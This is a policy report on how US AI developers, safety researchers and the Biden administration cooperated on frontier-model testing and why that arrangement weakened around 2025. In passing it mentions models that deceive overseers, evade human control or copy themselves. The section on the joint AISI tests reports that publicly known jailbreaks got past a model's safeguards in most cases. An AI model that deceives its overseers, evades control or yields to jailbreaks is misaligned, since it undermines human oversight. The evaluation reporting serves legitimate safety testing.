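# The breakdown of the US coalition of AI developers, safety researchers and government after the 2025 policy reversal

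## Who worked together on US frontier AI policy in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024 three groups shaped most of US policy on the most capable AI systems: executives at the companies that build them, researchers who study how such systems could cause severe harm, and officials in President Biden's administration. Together they worked out what companies should test for before releasing a model, what companies should tell the government, and which public body should examine the models. This report calls them "the coalition" for convenience, though they never formed an organisation. Their work produced several company pledges, an executive order and a small testing body in the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and most large developers spent that year lobbying against binding rules. The change came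 so quickly that it is unclear whether the three groups had built a partnership or had only shared interests for a while.

They worked on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Because the frontier moves, officials never settled on one way to define it. A 2023 pledge listed existing products that a new model had to surpass, an order later that year used the number of computing operations in training, and AISI's director preferred to look at what a model could do. They cared most about pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. A tester might give the model a hacking exercise or a problem about DNA sequences and see how far it gets. Before release, the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

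### What each partner gave and gained

Developers controlled access to their unreleased models, so any scheme for early testing needed either their consent or a law to compel them. In return for access, they wanted credibility and a hand in writing the rules. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, made the commercial case for safety in July 2024 at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. The companies also got expert help. Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the developer Anthropic, said in a statement in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that AISI's testing "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks".

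Safety researchers, who worked in universities, nonprofits, government and the companies themselves, contributed ideas about what to look for and many of the tests. Their influence shows most clearly in the vocabulary of White House documents, which by the end of 2023 mentioned models that copy themselves or deceive the people overseeing them. Both had long been worries of a fairly small research community. Some researchers also took government jobs, including Paul Christiano, AISI's head of safety and one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. There is less direct evidence of researchers' access to the president. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) has one line about a June 2023 meeting in San Francisco between Biden and "top experts and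 researchers", and does not name them.

The federal government could call chief executives to Washington and, within limits, require them to report, but it lacked people who understood the models. This is why Kelly emphasized recruiting from MIT and Stanford. She also offered the companies the government's own expertise as a reason to cooperate, pointing out that the defence and intelligence agencies knew about cyberattacks and that the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Health knew about biological risks.

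The coalition wrote the frontier-model parts of a wider agenda that other people also helped shape. Vice President Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July 2023, and both the pledges and the order contain much about bias, privacy and discrimination that would apply equally to far weaker systems.

### A request for licences

In May 2023 Biden and Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

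Altman asked Congress to regulate his own industry. He proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted in Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*. He also wanted independent audits and testing requirements. Licensing would have been stronger than anything the coalition went on to build, because a developer without a licence could not lawfully proceed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the idea's supporters included the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, but Congress never created the agency.

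Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* explained Altman's call for regulation at the time as strategy, since an executive who expects it does better to welcome it and help shape it. That may be right, but the hearing alone can't settle it, because a sincerely worried executive would have given much the same testimony. Altman did tell the senators that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". His return to the Senate in 2025, which Fortune (2025) judged "worlds away" from his first appearance, gives the strategic reading some support.

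### The White House commitments of July 2023

Without a statute, the administration asked for promises. On 21 July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A voluntary commitment in this sense is a public promise to government that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items:

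1. Test models by internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in security against hackers and insiders to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model what it is.
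4. Give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks.
6. Publish reports on models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Develop frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

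The first item is the one safety researchers would recognise as their own concern. It covers whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, helps find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems, or can copy itself.

The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the ones to exceed. These commitments therefore applied to no product available on the day of signing. The testing commitment required companies to draw on "independent domain experts" but gave the government no right to test anything. The text also used several soft verbs ("work toward", "prioritize") and named nobody to check compliance.

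The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration described the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies and the administration had therefore accepted, at least formally, that law would follow. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

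### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructs federal agencies. The two passages that matter for frontier models are both in section 4.

Section 4.1 of the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, 270 days to write voluntary guidelines for companies on red-teaming and on managing the risks of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear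 weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Section 4.2, by contrast, told the Commerce Department to impose requirements on companies. Any firm developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to keep the government informed about its training plans and their security, who owned and held the model weights, how well the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Congress had passed no AI statute for this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

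Until Commerce set better criteria, the order's reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Kelly explained in 2024 that most models then on sale had used up to about 10^25 operations, so the rule would mainly affect the next generation. She also thought computing power alone was a poor guide, since smaller and more efficient models kept surprising people on scientific benchmarks. AISI would therefore watch any model with a substantial jump in capability, whatever its size.

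The reporting duty was narrow. Until NIST finished its guidance, a company had to hand over the results of any relevant red-teaming "that the company has conducted", but the section did not require a minimum amount of testing, a passing result or permission to release. The permanent reporting rule was still unfinished at the end of July 2024. Kelly said that another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was writing it, and that open questions included whether companies would have to report safety incidents.

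### The AI Safety Institute and the Seoul commitments

In the same week as the order, while Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for the first international AI safety summit, Commerce announced that it would set up AISI inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) assigned AISI to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop testing standards, and draw on outside experts from industry, universities and civil society. Raimondo later appointed Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been one of the main people behind the order.

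AISI did research, ran tests and wrote guidance, but Kelly said it was "not a regulatory organization". It gathered about 280 companies, universities and other groups into a consortium that commented on its drafts. This gave developers, academics and civil society groups a formal role while officials were writing the standards. In July 2024 AISI published draft advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and a 45-day comment period. Kelly and her interviewer, Gregory Allen, described how such advice could influence companies without being law. For example, a bank could ask whether an AI supplier followed the advice and choose another supplier if it didn't.

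Meanwhile, the pledges had grown more demanding. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a second international summit in May 2024, and more joined later. The first sixteen were all seven original White House signatories, IBM, Elon Musk's xAI and seven firms from outside the United States, including China's Zhipu and France's Mistral. The preamble repeats the eight White House items in nearly the same order and wording.

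The new element was a threshold, the level at which a company would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company promised to define its threshold in a safety framework published before the next summit, in France. It would check its models against the threshold before release and, as appropriate, during training, and would explain what it would do if a model came too close. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the nearest the coalition came to a stopping rule, and the idea came from safety research. But each company set its own threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. There were already signs that companies might not keep such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from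 April that three of four developers had yet to give Britain's safety institute the early access they had agreed to.

### The testing agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that AISI had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set a framework for AISI to receive major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. A month earlier, Kelly had spoken of commitments from "all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with AISI on tests, and two of those developers now had written agreements.

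The timing suggests that developers also stood to gain by dealing with one cooperative federal tester instead of fifty state legislatures. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the news in the context of a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, Altman welcomed the agreement and added that "it's important that this happens at the national level". The only reason he gave was American leadership, but his statement is also consistent with a preference for federal testing over state regulation.

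These memoranda were the closest thing to a contract in the arrangement, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding. If OpenAI had stopped sending models, AISI could have complained but could not have enforced the agreement. The White House and Seoul commitments were only promises. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was the only part that bound developers by law, and a later president could revoke the order with a signature. AISI also rested on presidential direction, not on a statute.

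### One test from start to finish

The American and British institutes first published results together after testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them access to the model for a limited period before release. Staff at the two institutes ran separate tests and compared notes on method as they went. The tests covered four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

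US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how staff first ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed these faults and then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, and the model reasoned in text and proposed an action. The software carried out the action on an isolated computer and sent back the result. This loop continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

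In the American half, government staff tested the company's model, and outside researchers had designed many of the tests. For biology, AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work. LAB-Bench also reports how well PhD-level experts do on the questions. For the other areas, AISI used public sets of hacking challenges, machine-learning tasks and harmful requests. The British institute relied more on its own material, including 32 of the 47 cybersecurity challenges it used.

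The main scores, from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, compare the new model with the best of three earlier ones from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cybersecurity challenges solved | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks solved | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
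| Software engineering tasks solved | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks solved | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean little. The American cybersecurity set had 40 challenges, so scores of 32.5% and 35% represent 13 and 14 solved, and the standard error on such scores is about seven percentage points. Without software tools, the model did much worse than human experts on most types of biology question, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. The safeguard results were the most worrying. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, got past the version of the safeguards that the American institute tested. The British testers could also get around the safeguards routinely. Both institutes noted that other companies'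 models had the same weakness.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's public release on 22 October 2024 and published them on 19 November. In the technical report, they cautioned readers not to take the results as showing whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had studied a narrow set of questions in limited time, and they expected users to find better ways to get work out of the model and to defeat its safeguards.

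A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed the same pattern in December, but the report had no safeguards section. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summary credits specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping AISI, the kind of expertise Kelly had offered in July. The testers found that o1 performed about as well as earlier models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. They published the results on 18 December, thirteen days after o1's release.

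Neither institute could have delayed either model. AISI had no regulatory powers, and its memoranda gave it access to models but no legal power to stop their release. If the testers had found something alarming in October, they could have told Anthropic, and later the public. Anthropic had pledged in Seoul to hold a model back if the risk stayed above the company's own threshold, but Anthropic itself would have judged whether it did.

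## How can a durable partnership be told from a contingent alliance?

A durable partnership rests on shared beliefs or binding institutions, and it should survive a change of government or of commercial interest. A contingent alliance lasts only while its members' separate interests align. Little of the 2023–24 arrangement was enforceable, so it could last only while its members wanted it to. They may have wanted it because they shared beliefs, for instance that frontier models could do severe harm and that testing them before release would help, or because it happened to serve each member's own interests.

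In good times, a durable partnership is very hard to tell from a contingent alliance from outside. Altman's call for licences, for example, could have reflected worry about AI or self-interest. Members with these different motives start to behave differently when a pledge becomes burdensome or when the officials who asked for it leave office. Scholars have several accounts of why unlike groups cooperate on policy, which differ most in what they imply about those two situations.

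### Shared knowledge

Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on expertise and international policy, described epistemic communities as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Their causal beliefs distinguish them from interest groups, whose members can want the same thing without agreeing on what causes the problem, and their shared values distinguish them from professions. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesians may be an epistemic community.

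Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, although Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the idea had focused narrowly on groups of scientists. A developer's engineers or policy staff could therefore belong to the same community as a university researcher if they really held the same beliefs.

Haas thought such groups gain influence when a crisis or a scientific surprise leaves officials unsure what is happening, and sometimes what their own interests are. Officials then turn to specialists, who explain the causes and narrow the list of workable policies. If the specialists take posts inside agencies, their view of the problem becomes part of how the agencies work, and it can outlast the circumstances that brought them in.

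On this account, cooperation should survive a change of government to the extent that the experts keep their posts and the agencies keep their duties. Haas was cautious about how far this holds, noting that leaders sometimes call in experts only to justify what they already want to do, and that studies of American science policy had found scientists' influence small and short-lived. He also reported that technical cooperation between officials of different governments tended to decline as its subject became politically prominent, which suggests that cooperation on a subject as prominent as AI may be hard to sustain.

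Experts in a firm should hold to their view of the danger even when a rule becomes costly to the firm. In Haas's example, from the effort to protect the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists employed by a company stuck to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. But if evidence showed that their causal beliefs were wrong, Haas argued, members would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

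Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term "co-production" to describe how technical knowledge and political order shape each other as they develop. For example, a method for testing dangerous capabilities gives officials a reason to create a testing agency, whose needs then shape what counts as a dangerous capability. Co-production describes how knowledge and institutions arise, but it does not imply that they will last, since a new government, or firms facing new costs, can start remaking both.

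### Shared core beliefs

Paul Sabatier's *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (1991) defines an advocacy coalition as people from many public and private organisations who share a set of basic beliefs and try over time to change the rules of government institutions to further their goals. Sabatier first published this framework in 1988. A coalition's members can include legislators, officials, researchers, lobbyists and specialist reporters. It usually faces at least one rival coalition. "Policy brokers", who care more about keeping the system stable than about winning, mediate between them.

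Sabatier distinguished core beliefs from secondary ones, and later versions of the framework, such as Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), have three tiers. Deep core beliefs are a person's basic values in any field, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. Policy core beliefs concern one policy area, including how serious the problem is, what causes it, and how much to leave to the market. Secondary beliefs are about means. In the AI case, the view that government should check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a policy core belief, while the choice of 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold is a secondary one.

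Sabatier expected core beliefs, and so the membership of coalitions, to stay fairly stable for a decade or more. People learn from experience, but mostly about secondary matters. The core of a policy changes only when another coalition replaces the dominant one, and this usually follows events outside the policy area. He listed the Republican election victories of 1980 among the outside events that affected American air pollution policy after 1970.

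An election can end a coalition's policy without ending the coalition. If the AI developers, researchers and officials of 2023 had shared core policy beliefs, those who lost power would probably have stayed together in opposition and kept asking for much the same things. Members who found a rule burdensome would probably have bargained over its thresholds and deadlines but kept the principle. A member that dropped the principle as soon as it became burdensome likely never held it very firmly.

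The framework is difficult to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the AI coalition was less than two years old when the government changed, and Sabatier noted that early studies of new programmes, which covered only three or four years, often judged them too soon. Second, the framework focuses mainly on beliefs. Sabatier acknowledged that early applications had raised questions about its neglect of interests, and scholars are still trying to correct this. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) summarises a proposal by Pechmann and Hinkel to add "material beliefs", which are directed at short-term benefits for a person or their group, alongside "purposive" beliefs about what is good for society in the longer term. This change makes the framework more realistic, but it also means that membership of a coalition is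 no longer, by itself, evidence of a shared public purpose.

### Shared interests

While working in government, the economist Bruce Yandle expected industry to oppose costly regulations, but found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid of losing them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by analogy with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. Baptists and bootleggers can support the same law without agreeing about alcohol or even meeting.

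In the case of AI, safety researchers would be the Baptists and large developers would be the bootleggers, who might gain from a licence that smaller rivals could not afford. The researchers would be sincere, and some executives might be too, but the firms' support would depend on whether the rule benefited them.

Yandle treated regulation as a market that stays in balance until something disturbs it. On the demand side, firms may stop wanting a rule because of new technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in the price of labour or materials, or new information about who pays. In his clearest case, regulation protected the telephone company AT&T's monopoly but barred it from new fields, some of which its own inventions had helped create. Once those fields offered more growth and profit than the protected business, the monopoly was worth less to AT&T.

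On the supply side, Yandle pointed to the structure of agencies and to party control. His research on the Federal Trade Commission, where he was executive director, suggested that its behaviour shifted when the chair passed from one party to the other. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on her experience in several administrations, adds that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A new president may therefore drop the old Baptists but still welcome different ones.

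In a contingent alliance, AI developers could be expected to support a rule while it protected them or offered reassurance, and to drop it when it threatened to slow them down or a new government offered something better. Researchers would keep asking for the rule, but with less effect. Yet Yandle thought the market for regulation was fairly stable, because a rule won through a hard political struggle is difficult to remove while both groups still back it. A contingent alliance could last for decades if nothing disturbed it, so its age is weak evidence of what held it together.

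In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the idea "a perhaps novel but crude theory". Its main weakness here is that one can find a commercial motive for almost any company position after the fact. The theory is informative only when someone names the motive and then checks whether the company's position changed when the motive did.

### Five tests

Haas recommended measuring experts' influence by comparing policy before, during and after the period when they were active, and by reading their early publications, testimony and speeches to establish what they believed. The same method suggests five questions about the AI coalition after January 2025.

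| Question | Evidence of a durable partnership | Evidence of a contingent alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Did the shared institutions keep their functions? | The testing body keeps its access to models, its expert staff and its purpose under a new government | The body closes, or survives to do something else |
| Did members defend the arrangement at a cost to themselves? | Some give up money, access or office to keep it | Support stops when it becomes expensive |
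| Did stated beliefs change, or only policy demands? | Beliefs about the danger hold, and any new demand pursues the same end by other means | Members still describe the danger but drop the demands that followed from it, or change their beliefs without new evidence |
| Did the members split along lines of interest? | Disagreements cut across companies, researchers and officials | Each group, or each company, takes the side that pays it best |
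| Did cooperation return when interests converged again, and on whose terms? | Members work to restore the old aims before it pays them to | Members return when it pays, and whoever has most leverage sets the terms |

An institution's functions matter more than its name or budget in judging whether it has survived. An agency can survive a new name if it runs the same tests, but it does not survive losing access to unreleased models. Even survival does not prove that the partnership was durable, because a new administration may keep a testing body for its own purposes. Closure would also be ambiguous, because AISI depended on presidential direction. Its end would show that the institution was weak, but not whether its members had agreed with one another.

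Sacrifice is probably the best evidence of a durable partnership, because it is the hardest to fake. Haas mentions C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. A company's sacrifice is harder to judge than an individual's. A developer that supports a strict rule has to pay compliance costs, but it may come out ahead if its rivals would pay more, and its stance may also attract customers or recruits. Its sacrifice is only what remains after subtracting these gains.

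Suppose a developer keeps warning of catastrophe but drops its call for licences. If it now backs another measure with the same purpose, such as compulsory outside testing, it has changed a secondary belief, which Sabatier would expect from a loyal member of a coalition. If it backs no replacement, its belief in the danger was probably not driving the demand. A developer might also stop believing in the danger. Haas argues that experts ought to change their minds after new findings, but a change that follows a new president or a new market needs another explanation.

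Divisions of interest and belief often coincide, since people choose employers they agree with and tend to adopt their employers' views. Cases where the two differ are more useful, such as when a company's researcher sides with its critics or two developers with similar businesses take opposite positions. Some division is also normal. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. So a quarrel among the AI partners would not by itself show that they had never agreed on anything important.

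Renewed cooperation is the easiest result to misread, because it fits both a durable partnership and a contingent alliance. If a government that had dropped testing resumed it after a frightening incident, partners who had agreed about the danger all along would cooperate again once the obstacle was gone. Allies of convenience would do the same if the incident gave officials a political reason to act and developers a reason to want official approval. Haas's account also allows for renewed cooperation, because shocks lead officials to consult experts. The timing and terms of the return can distinguish the two. Shared belief becomes more likely if some members kept asking for the old scheme while it was unpopular, and the revived version restores its aims and the researchers' part in designing it. If the government or the companies rewrite the scheme around what they now need, it looks more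 like a new bargain.

### The tests on an older case

US airline regulation is a useful test case because both Sabatier and Yandle discuss it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled fares and routes, which protected established airlines from competition. By 1983 uniform regulated fares had ended, so the board had lost one of its main functions.

The reason is less clear. Yandle mainly emphasizes interests, arguing that rising energy prices, population shifts and new aircraft made the old airline rules worth less, and that published research drew attention to the change. Sabatier, citing a study by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, treats airline regulation as one of the best examples of ideas influencing policy, in which economists' criticisms of the board's inefficiency built up over many years.

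Both can be right, because they may describe different members of the coalition. Ideas seem to have mattered a good deal among officials, and Yandle himself credits the economist Alfred Kahn, who had chaired the board, with making a very great difference. For at least some airlines, support followed commercial position. Yandle reported in 1983 that some executives wanted the old cooperation back, and the only reason he gave was a commercial one, relief from the uncertainty of unregulated prices. Their wish is no evidence that they had ever thought the cooperation good for the public. The tests therefore have to be applied to each member of a coalition separately. In the AI case, the results could differ between the researchers, the officials and each of the developers.

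## Were the partners already dividing before January 2025?

By the summer of 2024, the partners disagreed openly about whether safety promises should become law, mainly over a California bill, SB 1047. Independent safety groups sponsored the bill, several large developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. But developers and federal officials were still cooperating more and more closely on testing.

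### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), he told start-up founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act, and he noted that Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's executive order.

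The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the order, if the computing power cost over $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

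Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol with any secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and could not have punished employees who told the state about dangers.

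If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

Wiener argued in his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that SB 1047 "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. This was partly true. The White House and Seoul pledges already covered testing, security for model weights and holding back a model that was too dangerous, but not yearly audits or lawsuits. In Seoul, each company had also kept the right to decide for itself whether a risk was intolerable, while under SB 1047 a court could have decided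 whether the company had taken reasonable care.

### The case against the bill

Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, as Meta did with its Llama models, because they would fear being held responsible for what other people did with them.

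In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition objected to the liability the bill would impose, comparing it to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever use the engine in a dangerous car. That overstated the final text, which required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. But developers did have to consider what others might do with modified copies of their models, so the worry had some basis.

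The coalition also argued that a state law was unnecessary, citing AISI's draft guidance and the White House commitments, which many of its members had signed. In July 2023 the signatories had said the commitments would last until regulation replaced them. A year later, a lobby that included some of those companies was citing the commitments as a reason not to regulate. Its defenders could fairly reply that the companies had always expected the rules to be national.

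OpenAI (2024) relied on this preference for national rules in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they had the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. He praised Executive Order 14110 and mentioned OpenAI's support for a Senate bill to give AISI congressional backing. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves.

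OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he asked for a US or global regulator. But Altman had also asked for independent audits and compulsory testing, and Kwon didn't propose a federal version of either in his letter. He wrote that the three federal bills OpenAI supported would back AISI, widen access to computing for research, and improve AI education.

### Anthropic's change of position

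Anthropic at first offered to support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to deter harm through liability instead of prescribing safety measures in advance. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, it asked him to remove, among other things, a proposed state Frontier Model Division, identity checks on customers buying large amounts of computing power, and any mention of perjury. On 15 August Wiener dropped the division and the perjury penalty, as Bustamante reports, but he kept the identity checks.

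On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator of these risks. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years. He also still had complaints about the bill, including that its whistleblower protections were too broad.

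Commercial interest alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the two companies. They sold similar products, would have faced the same duties, and already had safety frameworks roughly like those the bill required. But supporting the bill required little of Anthropic. It had won many of the changes it wanted, and Amodei thought companies like his could manage the remaining burden. Anthropic might also have benefited from a law that made rivals publish their safety plans, since it already published its own.

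The other large developers also did not behave like Yandle's bootleggers, who supported regulation because it protected them from competition. SB 1047 exempted most start-ups and applied mainly to the large developers, so it offered them little such protection.

### Researchers and Democrats on both sides

The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with harms from AI; and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, also supported it. The White House pledges had no means of enforcement, and Hinton said the country needed "legislation with real teeth".

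Other AI researchers disagreed, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. In a statement publicised by CalChamber (2024), researchers criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and warned that the bill would discourage the open release of models that academics study. The signatories were questioning the methods on which pre-deployment testing depends. If safety researchers formed an epistemic community in Haas's sense, it included only some AI researchers.

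Biden's party was divided too. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill. Even after the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that there were "still substantial problems" with the bill's underlying structure.

### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities at the end of August. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a threshold based on cost and computing power could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

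His first objection resembles Elizabeth Kelly's view that computing power alone was a poor guide to a model's abilities. His second is less persuasive for a bill about catastrophic harm, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as an office assistant.

Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, and that there should be enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he wanted rules based on more evidence, and he cited AISI's unfinished guidance as an example of the right kind of work. SB 1047 itself would have required developers to consider that guidance.

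It is hard to know how much company pressure mattered. OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024). But Newsom also had his own reasons, including that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### Had the companies kept their promises?

There was less need for a law if companies were reliably keeping their 2023 commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies were doing so. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31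 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with government, through their agreements with AISI.

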